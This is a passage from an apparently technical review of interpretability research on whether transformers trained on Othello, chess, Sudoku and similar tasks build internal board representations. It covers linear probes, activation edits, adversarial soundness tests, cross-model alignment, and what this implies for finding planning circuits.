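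The illegal moves that follow replaced moves are harder to explain away. With a 1% chance of replacement per move, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one replacement. Since 34% of all games became illegal, roughly three quarters of the games with a replacement did. Without replacements, all of the championship model's games were legal, even though its top prediction is illegal 5.17% of the time on games between human players. At that rate, only about 4% of 60-move games would be free of illegal moves. The model's own games evidently lead to positions where it makes far fewer mistakes.

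In Othello, probe accuracy and the new tests rank the two models in the same order. Li and colleagues' best probe got more than five times as many squares wrong on the championship model as on the other model. These figures don't support Vafa and colleagues' statement that the two models scored similarly on earlier measures.

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for routes through Manhattan. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on random walks, a linear probe found the current intersection 99% of the time, and nearly every predicted turn was possible. The model scored at least 0.99 on distinction but only 0.50 on compression, which tests whether it allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place. Compression was perfect when the test covered only the next turn, so the disagreements between two such routes are rare and only show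 up over long continuations. The training objective seems to matter, since *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on taxi routes for a transformer trained to predict its next internal state.

A related objection is that a model may not rely on the board when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested this by further training a 12-layer Othello transformer on small sets of games with random labels, where games with the same board always had the same label. If the model naturally based its predictions on the board, it should then label other games with matching boards alike. It scored 0.703 on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, while the same network without any Othello training scored 0.708.

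They also trained models to output the board. Mamba, a recurrent architecture, often predicted a wrong board that still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. This fits the earlier finding that Othello models represent a square less accurately when it has no effect on the next move. The result is weaker evidence that the network doesn't represent the full board, because further training on a few examples shows what a network learns most easily, and a transcript contains much besides the board.

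### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if its top choice is legal after every legal sequence of moves. Because this definition considers only the top choice, it doesn't need a probability threshold. One counterexample proves that a model is unsound, and they built opponents to find one.

Their 24 chess models have 12 layers and 86 million parameters each. They cover every combination of the six sets of games described earlier and four training objectives:

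- **Next token:** predict the move that came next in the game.
- **Distribution:** give equal probability to every square from which a piece can legally move, then to every legal destination for that piece.
- **Next token plus board:** also train a linear probe on the last layer, together with the model, to output the board.
- **Distribution plus board:** combine the distribution objective with the same probe.

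On unseen games of the kind they trained on, the 12 models with the three largest training sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Each model then played Black in 1,000 games that began with ten moves from its own training data. White, a program, made only legal moves. Before each move, it checked how much probability the model would give to illegal replies and chose the move that made this total largest. The table gives the percentage of games in which the model broke the rules:

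| Training games | Next token | Distribution | Next token plus board | Distribution plus board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| 2 million random | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| 10 million random | 99.4 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 91.1 |
| 500,000 human | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 64.4 | 98.5 | 66.1 | 99.0 |
| 16 million human | 48.1 | 95.1 | 41.7 | 94.7 |

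None of the models is sound, and 20 of the 24 failed in more than 90% of games. More training data helps, though this is hard to see in the table because so many rates are close to 100%. Models trained on more data lasted longer against a simpler version of the opponent, which considers only the most likely illegal reply. Games against the next-token models trained on 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games lasted an average of 21, 28 and 52 moves after the opening.

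The next-token models trained on Stockfish and Lichess games look the most robust, but their robustness depends on familiar openings. Against the simpler opponent, the model trained on 16 million human games failed in roughly 39% of games that began with moves from its training data. When games began with 20, 40 or 60 random moves instead, it failed in 67%, 79% and 86% of them. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such a model steers its games back towards familiar positions because it predicts good moves as well as legal ones. The championship Othello model behaves similarly.

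The failure rates are inflated because a model also fails if it wrongly predicts that the game is over, and 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns. Training on such games encourages models to predict early endings, but some models trained only on games that ended by the rules also often make this mistake.

The other problem is game length. Balogh and Jelasity removed games longer than 150 moves from the training data, and many models suddenly become unreliable past that point. They take this as a sign that the models have no abstract board. A simpler explanation is that this architecture learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for later places received no training. The distribution model trained on 10 million random games failed in 87.4% of games against an opponent that moved at random, but illegal moves and wrong endings account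 for only 11.8 percentage points in the published breakdown. Games that ran past move 150 probably account for most of the rest.

However, length can't explain all the results. Against the simpler steering opponent, the same breakdown accounts for 83.8 of that model's 99.2 percentage points. Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models with the Llama architecture, which encodes position differently. These were slightly less sound than the original models and made most of their errors before move 150.

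### A correct board beside an illegal move

A model might make an illegal move because its representation of the board is wrong in that position, or because it doesn't use that representation to choose moves. To distinguish these explanations, Balogh and Jelasity compared the board decoded by a last-layer probe with the moves the model makes. Four results suggest that the decoded board and the moves are only weakly related.

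The joint training is the clearest example. With the three largest training sets, it raised probe accuracy to at least 99.99%, yet the models failed about as often as before. A model can thus represent the board almost perfectly in its last layer and still lose most of its games to an opponent that provokes illegal moves.

Another opponent chose the legal move that made the probe's error as large as possible, which caused large errors in the decoded board. The next-token model trained on 10 million random games failed in only 54.1% of games against this opponent, compared with 67.3% against random moves. If the model chose its moves from the decoded board, these errors should have led it to play illegally.

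For the 12 models with the most training data, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves that this opponent did provoke were legal on the probe's board. If the models had applied the rules correctly to that board, the figure would have been 100%.

The last result concerns directions in the last layer's vector x. For each position, Balogh and Jelasity computed two gradients,

g_board = ∇ₓ (probe's loss) and g_move = ∇ₓ (loss of the move prediction)

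A gradient is the direction of change in x that raises the loss fastest. If the predicted move depended on the decoded board, a change that made the decoded board less accurate should often make the move prediction worse too, and the gradients of the two losses would partly align. Their average cosine distance was between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 means they are at right angles. Small changes that affect the probe's board therefore have almost no effect on the predicted move.

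A model can also represent the board correctly but make an illegal move because it applies the rules badly. The kinds of errors suggest that this happens. In all of the models, the most common errors included moving a piece that is blocked or can't answer a check, and moves such as jumping over another piece. Only trying to move a missing piece or an opponent's piece is clear evidence that the model has the board wrong.

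Large language models also make illegal moves when they don't have to follow a game. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 on random arrangements of pieces. When the player to move was in check, between 21.9% and 99.3% of their moves were illegal, depending on the model. In the other random positions, the range was 0.9% to 87.8%.

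### Why the last layer is the wrong place to look

The main weakness of this evidence is that every probe reads the last layer. A board represented there comes too late to affect the choice of move, as in the one-layer Othello model. Even if a model relied on its board in earlier layers, we would expect the board in the last layer to be unrelated to the move.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edits to an eight-layer Othello model likewise worked in the middle layers but not in the last two. Chawla and colleagues, whose edits switch an Othello model from one set of rules to another, similarly note that the remaining layers compute with a vector edited after any of layers 1 to 7, but an edit after layer 8 can only relabel a finished output.

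The same applies to joint training, since a board that the model has to produce in its last layer can't help it choose a move. Middle-layer edits did change the moves of Davis and Sukthankar's chess model, which also has 12 layers and reads UCI notation. Balogh and Jelasity have shown that their models are unsound and that the last-layer board does not drive the moves, but they have not ruled out another board that does.

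To settle this, researchers could probe every layer at positions where these models choose illegal moves. If the board decoded from a middle layer is wrong on a square that matters, they could correct it and see whether the illegal move disappears. If the board is right, they could use two sequences that lead to the same board, like those in the compression test, with the model choosing a legal move after the first and an illegal move after the second. Copying activations from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, would show where the runs diverge. The experiment also needs controls that copy activations from unrelated boards and make random changes of the same size, as in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*.

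If correcting the internal board removes the illegal moves, the models use a board that is sometimes inaccurate. If the board is already right and the runs diverge only in later layers, the models are misapplying the rules. If researchers try several edit strengths and directions on the middle-layer board and nothing changes, even where play is legal, Balogh and Jelasity are right that the board has no causal role.

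### Rule violations in the Othello model

The Othello model trained on random games does very well on the compression test but sometimes makes illegal moves. Cao and colleagues had it play 1,000 games, drawing each move at random from its predicted probabilities, and 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move. About 0.2% of the moves drawn this way were illegal, compared with 0.01% of the model's top choices, because sampling sometimes picks moves to which the model gives little probability.

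They sorted violations into three classes: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without outflanking anything, and making a move that only the other player could make. Then they replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the activations after the sixth layer, at the position of the replaced move. One probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy.

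Moves to occupied squares were the hardest to recognise, although emptiness is the easiest fact to read from the model. This may be because the probe reads the activations after the move. By then the square is occupied either way, and the activations may contain little evidence that it was occupied before the move.

Cao and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no labelled examples. They measured how far the activations z move from one turn to the next,

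dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

and compared this with the usual distance at the same point in legal games. Steps tend to be shorter after an illegal move. A detector based on this had an AUROC of 0.68, or 0.75 when they measured the distance in the activations of a sparse autoencoder. It worked best (0.76) for moves that outflank nothing, possibly because such a move turns over no discs and so changes less of the encoded board. At the threshold they chose, it also flagged 37% of legal moves, too many for a practical alarm.

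The model's activations therefore reflect many illegal moves that someone else inserts into a game. Cao and colleagues did not report the board probe's output when the model itself played an illegal move, so their results don't show whether the activations also reflect the model's own mistakes.

### Othello and a simulated visual world

Brodjian and colleagues asked when researchers can also edit a state that a probe can decode. They trained transformers of the same size, about 25 million parameters, on Othello, three simplified versions of it, and Rayworld, a simulated scene in which two discs move at constant speed. In Rayworld, the model receives each frame only as a row of up to 128 brightness values, without the discs' positions.

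The researchers edited each model in two ways. One used the directions of a linear probe. The other used an inverse map, a small network trained to produce a full activation vector from a given state. The edit scores below range from −1, if the prediction still matches the original state, to +1, if it matches the edited one. Probe skill is the share of a simple guessing baseline's error that the probe removes.

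| Environment | Linear probe skill | Edit with probe | Edit with inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Discs go next to one's own, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Discs go next to one's own, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

The model with the most accurate probe responds least to edits. In its game, which has standard placement and no flips, discs always fill the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's colour follows from its square. A probe can therefore read the colours perfectly even from an untrained network, and the model never needs to represent them separately.

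Rayworld fails in a different way. After an edit, the linear probe decodes exactly the intended positions, but the predicted frame hardly changes. Brodjian and colleagues think the model predicts the next frame by shifting and refining its recent frames, without ever building a map of where the discs are. The inverse map succeeds because it writes an approximation of the half-finished next frame.

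Their explanation is that training only pushes a model to keep the information it needs for prediction. Many summaries simpler than the board predict equally well in Rayworld, but few do in standard Othello. To test this explanation, they changed the viewpoint from frame to frame and made the model finalize its internal state before it received the next viewpoint. In a version with eight rays, the score for edits made with the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

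A failed probe edit doesn't prove that the state is absent. In the version with adjacent placement and no flips, Brodjian and colleagues also changed two discs at once, so that the new board could occur in a real game. Probe edits failed again, but the inverse map scored +0.88.

### Four separate properties

Much of the disagreement about world models in games comes from treating four properties as one. An encoded board can be decodable, the model can use it, the model can be correct on familiar games, and it can be correct on all legal games. Each needs its own test:

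| Property | Test | Example that has it | Example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Probe beats untrained networks and simple predictors | Othello-GPT, random games | One-layer checkers model |
| Used | Edits change the moves as the rules require | Othello-GPT, middle layers | One-layer Othello model |
| Correct on familiar games | Errors on unseen games from the same source as the training games | Balogh and Jelasity's models with the most data, nearly | Championship Othello model |
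| Correct on all legal games | Search for counterexamples | None known | All 24 of Balogh and Jelasity's models |

The last two rows can refer to either the board or the moves, and the examples here concern the moves. Familiar games are also the easier test for boards. The networks that Walker and Lyons trained on the board itself made far more errors in random games than in human ones.

A model can use an internal board that is often wrong, and it can play familiar games correctly without using one at all. Even correct play in every legal game would not prove that a model has an internal board, because a lookup table could play tic-tac-toe correctly without one. Test games also cannot establish that a model plays every legal game correctly, however many are used, because it may still make an illegal move in a legal game outside the test.

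## When two models have the same encoding

Linear probes can read a board from models of Othello, chess and checkers. Chawla and colleagues conclude from results like these that the same geometry appears "across games, architectures, and scales". That could mean at least four things, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

| Meaning of "same" | What it requires of two models | How to test it |
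|---|---|---|
| Same facts | The same board is decodable from both | Train a separate probe on each model |
| Same variables | Both describe the board in the same terms, such as mine and yours, and use that description | Compare probes with different labels, then edit |
| Same directions | A rotation turns one model's board directions into the other's | Align the two sets of directions |
| Same circuit | The same algorithm computes the board in both | Take both models apart |

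Each row requires more than the one above it. For example, one model could store that e5 is "black" and another that e5 is "mine". A nonlinear probe would read the same board from both, although they use different variables.

### Lining up directions with a rotation

Two separately trained models will almost never store a fact in the same direction, because training starts from random weights. This difference can be entirely superficial. Suppose R is a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I. Replace every residual stream vector x in a network with Rx, and every matrix W that reads from the residual stream with WRᵀ. Each reading is then unchanged:

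WRᵀ(Rx) = Wx

If we also rotate the matrices that write to the residual stream, the network makes the same predictions as before, apart from some details of how it normalises its vectors. But every direction in it has changed, so a direct comparison would make the original and rotated networks look unrelated.

Procrustes alignment removes this kind of difference. With aᵢ for the direction of fact i in one model and bᵢ for its direction in the other, it finds the rotation (reflections also count) that minimises

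Σ ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖²

Here is an example with three models, two facts and two dimensions:

| Fact | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5 is mine | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| c4 is mine | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The cosine similarity between A and B is 0 for both facts. But a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so after alignment the similarity is 1.

No rotation can match model C to model A exactly, because C's two directions are 37° apart, A's are 90° apart, and rotation preserves angles. The best rotation splits the 53° mismatch evenly, which leaves each direction about 27° off and gives a similarity of 0.89. That seems high for two models that organise the facts so differently. In A the two facts are independent, while in C any push towards "e5 is mine" also pushes towards "c4 is mine".

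A similarity score after rotation needs a baseline, especially in high dimensions. A rotation of 512 dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 adjustable numbers, more than the 98,304 in a linear probe for the whole Othello board. Rotation preserves the angles between directions within each set, so only differences between the two sets' angles limit the fit. Random directions in such a large space are all roughly at right angles to each other, so even two random sets will align fairly well.

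### Mine or white in chess

Othello-GPT represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move. It is harder than it looks to establish whether chess models do the same, because of how researchers select the positions for their probes.

When White is to move, "mine" and "white" are labels for exactly the same pieces. A probe trained only on such positions would be equally accurate whichever of the two the model stores. The same is true of a probe trained only on Black's turns. To separate the encodings, researchers have to pool positions from both players and train one probe with each set of labels:

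| Pooled mine/yours probe | Pooled white/black probe | What the model stores linearly |
|---|---|---|
| accurate | inaccurate | relative colour |
| inaccurate | accurate | absolute colour |
| accurate | accurate | both |

In Othello-GPT, the scores are 99.6% and 75%, which puts it clearly in the first row.

The high accuracies of Karvonen's separate probes for White's and Black's moves are therefore compatible with either encoding. His evidence for a relative encoding is the 86% accuracy of his pooled white/black probe, but he gives no score for a pooled mine/yours probe to compare it with.

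He also read the two players' positions at different characters, and the model may arrange its vectors somewhat differently at each. A pooled probe could handle this difference if the space had enough dimensions, but 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares already make 768 directions in a space of 512 dimensions. Interference between these directions could lower the pooled score even if the model stored absolute colours.

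So the 86% is evidence for a relative encoding, but it isn't conclusive. Comparing the two sets of probes directly, as Nanda did for Othello, would be a better check. If the encoding is relative, the direction for a white knight on f3 when White is to move should resemble the direction for a black knight on f3 when Black is to move.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports that interpretable features typically describe the board from the view of the player to move. To avoid complications from this, the paper uses activations only from just before White's moves. At those points, "my king is pinned" and "the white king is pinned" mean the same thing, so the paper's sparse autoencoders can't show whether a model encodes pieces by player to move or by color.

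Balogh and Jelasity pooled both players, and their probes for absolute colour still got up to 97% of squares right on models that had not trained jointly with a probe. Some of this accuracy comes from a piece's location, which hints at its colour (a pawn on a2 is nearly always white), but a score this high is hard to explain without absolute colour in the activations. Their jointly trained models don't provide evidence either way, because training forced those models to produce absolute labels. They trained no relative probes, so their models could also store relative colour.

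The fixed-colour probes of Davis and Sukthankar also scored well, but their short 2025 paper doesn't state how they pooled the positions. In a fuller account of a 12-layer chess model, Davis and colleagues describe taking activations from the last five tokens of each game. Games can end on either player's move, so this sample includes positions after moves by both players. If the fixed-colour probes used the same procedure, the model in the short paper also stores absolute colour.

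The evidence therefore does not show that chess models represent the board with the same variables as Othello-GPT. The evidence for relative colour comes from models with 25 and 50 million parameters that read single characters, while the evidence for absolute colour comes from models with about 85 million parameters that read whole squares in UCI notation.

A chess model might benefit from encoding both a piece's color and whether it belongs to the player to move, because Black's and White's pawns move in opposite directions. In Othello, both players follow the same rules. A white pawn on e4 captures on d5 and f5, while a black one captures on d3 and f3, so "my pawn on e4" is not enough to determine its moves. Apart from castling, the other pieces move the same way for both sides. Karvonen guesses that the model learns one program for choosing moves and reuses it for both players, but that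 program would still have to account for the pawns' direction. Pooled probes scored separately for pawns and other pieces would show whether models treat them differently.

### Similarity between language models

Yuan and Søgaard made the broadest comparison of separately trained models. They ran pairs of models on the same Othello games and took the vectors from the last decoder layer at each move. They then learned a map from one model's vectors to the other's, using software designed to match word vectors between languages.

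In the supervised version, 1,000 games supplied matching pairs of vectors. The unsupervised version had no pairs. Instead, a small network tried to distinguish mapped vectors from real ones, and training adjusted the map to fool it. Repeated Procrustes alignment then refined both maps. The table gives the average cosine similarity for models trained on random games:

| Models | Parameters (billions) | Supervised (%) | Unsupervised (%) |
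|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and BART | 0.1 and 0.1 | 93.1 | 91.3 |
| GPT-2 and T5 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 85.0 | 80.1 |
| BART and T5 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 84.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-2 and Mistral | 0.1 and 7 | 77.2 | 82.6 |
| BART and Mistral | 0.1 and 7 | 79.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama-2 and Mistral | 7 and 7 | 74.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5 and Llama-2 | 7 and 7 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

With championship games, the scores range from 69.2% to 96.1%. Flan-T5, the seventh model family in the study, appears only in a separate comparison of layers.

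Yuan and Søgaard interpret the scores as similarity in the board features the models learned. But the last layer's vector is used to score the next move, so two models that predict similar moves should have similar vectors there, however they arrived at those predictions. The paper's comparison of a 12-layer GPT-2 with a 12-layer Flan-T5 is consistent with this, since similarity was highest in the late layers, particularly layer 11, where the predictions are nearly complete.

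The similarity is also unlikely to come from the models representing the board accurately, because they had trained on only 20,000 games. BART and Mistral have the highest similarity, 97.2%, but each predicts an illegal move about a third of the time.

Yuan and Søgaard report no baseline from untrained models or from mismatched positions. Without one, it is hard to know what 80% means, since a large component common to all vectors can produce a high cosine by itself. Suppose each vector is the sum of a fixed part of length 2 and a part of length 1 that varies with the position, at right angles to the fixed part. If the varying parts of two positions are unrelated, the cosine between their vectors is

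2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

A common component might also explain why the unsupervised map scores higher than the supervised one for three of the seven pairs, even though it uses less information.

The models clearly have something in common, but this is weak evidence that they share a representation of the board. A more direct test would map vectors from a middle layer of one model into the other and apply the second model's board probe. If the probe recovered the correct board from these vectors, but not from an untrained model's vectors mapped the same way, the two models would share board directions up to the map.

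### Two games in one network

MetaOthello, the set of games that Chawla and colleagues built, allows a comparison of the board directions themselves. It contains ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and three variants:

- **NoMidFlip:** a move flips only the two outermost discs of an outflanked line, so the result differs from Classic only when a line has three or more.
- **DelFlank:** the game begins from a more spread-out position, players place discs next to their own, and outflanked discs leave the board.
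- **Iago:** the rules are those of Classic, but each token stands for a different square.

The 8-layer models were trained on either 20 million random games of one kind or 40 million games split equally between two kinds. The models predicted moves almost perfectly in every case.

For the alignment, they took models trained on two games, trained a probe for each game on the same network, and compared the directions square by square:

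| Directions compared | Raw cosine similarity | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | at most about 0.05 higher |
| Classic and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | about 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random baseline for Iago | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The raw similarities are meaningful because both sets of directions belong to one network. The model uses nearly the same directions for Classic and NoMidFlip. A similarity of 0.90 is about 69% of the way from the baseline of 0.68 to a perfect match, and 0.98 is about 94% of the way.

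The baseline may be too low, though. Chawla and colleagues made it by shuffling the probes' weights, which also removes any structure that comes from the games. Lee and colleagues' test with random codes showed that the game alone gives a probe some of its board-like layout. Classic and Iago have identical statistics in this respect, so their probes could have similar angles for reasons that have little to do with the network. Training both probes on an untrained network would give a fairer baseline.

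A second experiment with Iago is more convincing. Chawla and colleagues fitted a single rotation to pairs of activations from equivalent Classic and Iago games, pooled over all layers and moves. Then they ran the model on new Classic games, rotated the residual stream after one layer, and ran the remaining layers on the result. They scored the output on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction of the equivalent Iago moves and 0 is uniform guessing. The score was −2.9 without the rotation and close to 1 when they applied it after any layer from 1 to 7.

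The later layers can continue an Iago game from a rotated Classic position, which would be unlikely if the rotation matched only superficial features. Comparing Iago with Classic is also the closest this study comes to comparing two separate models, because their raw directions are unrelated. Training seems to have produced the same arrangement twice, once for each vocabulary, but both developed in the same set of weights, so one may have influenced the other.

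The unrelated raw directions also fit an earlier result that Chawla and colleagues cite. In *mOthello* (2024), Hua, Yun and Pavlick trained models on Othello game records written in several artificial vocabularies. The representations aligned across vocabularies only if the vocabularies shared some tokens.

To find out whether the model also uses the shared directions, Chawla and colleagues edited its representation of the board in one game with the other game's probe. This worked nearly as well as using the right probe, even for Classic and DelFlank, whose directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.67. The size of the edits makes this less surprising. They had a strength of 5 in all eight layers, and a vector of length 5 with a cosine of 0.67 still moves the activations 3.4 units in the right direction and 3.7 units perpendicular to it. The perpendicular movement evidently did little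 harm. The result shows that the two games' directions overlap enough for a strong edit to work, not that they are identical.

### How one model keeps two rule sets apart

Shared directions cause a problem when the same moves lead to different boards in the two games. The model trained on Classic and NoMidFlip handles this by using less similar directions for squares whose contents differ more often between the games. By layer 8, how often the contents differ accounts for 95% of the variance in similarity. The directions for "empty" are almost the same in both games, because a disc never leaves the board in either.

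Chawla and colleagues traced how the model distinguishes the two games. The MLP block of layer 4 writes most of the signal, mainly on the squares where the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes it on. They tested this on openings that are legal in both games. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one game, they measured the share on Classic moves. That share was 0.48 without an edit, 0.68 when they pushed these components towards Classic, and 0.01 when they pushed them towards NoMidFlip. The same procedure on the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

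Classic and DelFlank diverge so quickly that the model does not keep both boards. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal Classic games at move 10. On sequences that are legal in both games, a probe for the DelFlank board was right on about 67% of squares after layer 5, compared with 99% for the Classic probe. To make the model treat such a sequence as DelFlank, Chawla and colleagues had to edit layers 2 and 3, because edits at layer 5 came too late.

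The experiments used one architecture and one training run per model. They included models trained on single games but did not align the directions of one such model with those of another. The results therefore show that one network reuses its board directions when the rules allow it, which is weaker than showing that separate networks converge on the same ones.

### Sudoku without cells

In Othello and chess, probes that look for the contents of each square work very well, which suggests that transformers trained on these games divide the board into squares. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found an exception to this pattern in Sudoku, where the player fills a 9×9 grid so that each digit appears once in every row, column and 3×3 box.

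They trained an 8-layer transformer of width 576, which has about 42 million parameters, on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell. The model fills in 98.4% of cells correctly on unseen puzzles. They then trained three kinds of linear probe on the activations at the marker that ends the list of clues:

| Question for the probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
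| Which digit is in this cell? | about 80% |
| Which digits could still go in this cell? | 100% |
| Which digits are already in this row, column or box? | 100% |

The last two questions are closely related. A 3 can go in an empty cell if its row, column and box don't contain a 3 yet. Suppose the model stores "3 is in this row", "3 is in this column" and "3 is in this box" as three directions of equal length at right angles, ρ, κ and β. The direction for "3 can go here" is then

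−(ρ + κ + β)

Two cells in the same row but different boxes share one of the three terms, so their directions should have a cosine similarity of 1/3. The similarity should be 2/3 for cells that also share a box, because they have two terms in common, and 0 for cells with no terms in common. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33, 0.65 and −0.02 after layer 6. The model evidently represents each cell's candidates as sums of facts about rows, columns and boxes.

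The model also uses these facts. Several middle-layer attention heads each attend mainly to one part of the grid, such as a box or three adjacent columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow took three such heads and, one at a time, replaced each head's output with its average. The scores of illegal placements in the head's own area rose by 0.94 to 1.69, while the scores in a comparable area elsewhere fell slightly.

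They also edited the row, column and box directions to indicate that a digit was already present, and the model's top choice changed in about 99% of cases. This is weaker evidence, because the edits had nearly the same effect in the first layers, where the probes for these facts are not yet accurate, so some of the change probably came from general disruption.

The model may still record individual cells, since 80% is far above guessing and a nonlinear probe might do better. But the result shows that the squares of the board are not always the most natural units. As with black and white in Othello, a mediocre score from a linear probe was a sign that the researchers had tested for the wrong variables.

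### Why encodings recur

If different models have similar encodings, one possible reason is a general pressure on networks to represent the world in the same way. Chawla and colleagues mention the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture by Huh and colleagues that diverse training drives networks towards representations with the same geometry. A simpler explanation is that the rules of a game make certain variables useful, so any model that learns to predict legal moves will tend to find them.

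The two explanations make different predictions when the task changes. If the rules determine the encoding, changing the rules should change the encoding, and it does. In Sudoku, legality depends on rows, columns and boxes, and so does the representation. In the mixed Othello model, the directions diverge on the squares where the rules differ. In a variant of Othello where a disc's square determines its colour, Brodjian and colleagues found that the model had no editable representation of disc colours.

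This evidence favours the plainer explanation for which variables a model stores. It is weaker evidence about the angles between directions, which a general pressure could still affect. The rotation that converts Classic into Iago matches far more than a list of variables, but both games have the same rules and statistics, so this match could arise without a general pressure. A better test would compare the board directions, rather than whole last-layer vectors, of networks that learn the same game but differ in architecture or training method.

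A general pressure toward similar encodings might make models more alike as they grow, whatever the task. But if the similarity comes from the game's rules, a larger model should share a smaller one's variables only as long as both need them for the same purpose. For example, a chess model that has to predict strong moves may need to represent attacks and pawn structure, which a model of random games can ignore.

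### Which kinds of sameness researchers have tested across sizes

| Meaning of "same" | Evidence from models of different sizes |
|---|---|
| Same facts | Othello and checkers from 3 to 25 million parameters; chess at 25 and 50 million |
| Same variables | Relative colour in Othello from 3 to 25 million, with edits that work at 13 and 25 million; unresolved in chess |
| Same directions | None for board directions; whole last-layer vectors from 0.1 to 7 billion |
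| Same circuit | None |

In the last-layer comparison, a difference in size between the two models had no clear effect. With the supervised method and random games, the two pairs that combine a small model with a large one average 78%, compared with 77% for the two pairs of large models and 88% for the three pairs of small models. With championship games, the mixed pairs have the highest average. These figures have the same weaknesses as the rest of that study, and the models differ in much more than size.

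Circuits are harder to compare because researchers have worked out only parts of them. The known Othello circuits come mostly from a single 25-million-parameter model, and Mei's proposed algorithm for chess also describes just one model. There are some resemblances between games. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in the last layer of the Sudoku model that each detect when a particular cell has only one possible digit left, much as Othello-GPT has separate neurons for patterns at particular places on the board. The resemblance is only in style and probably comes from the shared architecture.

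Board directions would be much easier to test. Karvonen has published both of his chess models. They were trained on the same games and have the same width, so a rotation can map one residual stream onto the other without padding. Researchers could align the board directions after layer 6 of the 8-layer model with those after layer 12 of the 16-layer model, where the two reach similar accuracy. For comparison, they would also need a second 8-layer model trained from different random weights. If the 16-layer model matched the first 8-layer model as closely as the second 8-layer model did, doubling the depth would have made no measurable difference to how the directions are arranged.

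## From an encoded board to planning

The encoded board matters to alignment researchers mainly because it might help them find planning circuits that small and large models share. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system that plans needs a representation of the present state.
2. Small models trained on game records form such a representation.
3. Larger models form the same one.
4. A planning circuit that reads this representation in a small model could therefore recur in a larger one.

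The second step holds for Othello and chess models with up to about 100 million parameters, at least on familiar games. The third depends on what "same" means, and the evidence from models of different sizes shows little more than which facts they encode. The conclusion is only that a circuit could recur. Showing that one does would also require a small model with a planning circuit and a larger model whose training rewards the same circuit, and board probes provide neither.

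Even if the first step is right, finding a board says little about whether a model plans. If every planner encodes the board, then

P(plans | encodes board) = P(plans) / P(encodes board)

Suppose 90% of models trained on games encode the board, 10% plan, and every model that plans also encodes the board. Finding that a model encodes the board then raises the chance that it plans from 10% to about 11%. Finding that it doesn't encode the board would be far more informative, because that would rule out planning.

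### How much of the state a planner needs

The best theoretical support for the first step comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). It proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. An observer can reconstruct this model from the agent's choices, and better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. The proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and can observe its environment completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

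The theorem applies to agents with many goals, and a program whose only goal is to win at chess does not obviously qualify. The theorem also places the model in the agent's choices as a whole, so it does not imply that a linear probe could read the state from the activations.

A network that plays well might keep only the information that affects its next move, because it has to distinguish two positions only if they call for different moves. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, give an example from an image-generating model they trained to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. In one puzzle, the model chose a rook sacrifice that forces mate. They removed one piece at a time and measured how far the model's confidence fell. The choice depended mainly on the queen that gives the final checks and on the bishop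 and pawn that cover the king's escape squares.

But the pieces that matter can change completely from one position to the next. When Razlighi and colleagues added a white bishop on c3 in the same puzzle, the best move became an immediate checkmate by the queen, and the model switched to it. A network has to process most of the board before it can determine which squares to ignore.

Training a model to predict the next move over varied games also encourages it to represent squares that don't affect that move, since a pawn that is irrelevant now may determine which moves are legal ten moves later. This argument is weaker for transformers than for people, because a transformer can use the full move list to recompute a square when it becomes relevant. Still, Rofin and colleagues found that predicting later moves does lead an Othello model to represent squares that have no effect on the next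 move, though less accurately. Karvonen's Stockfish-trained chess model also represented the board at least as accurately as the one trained on human games, so stronger play did not lead it to drop squares.

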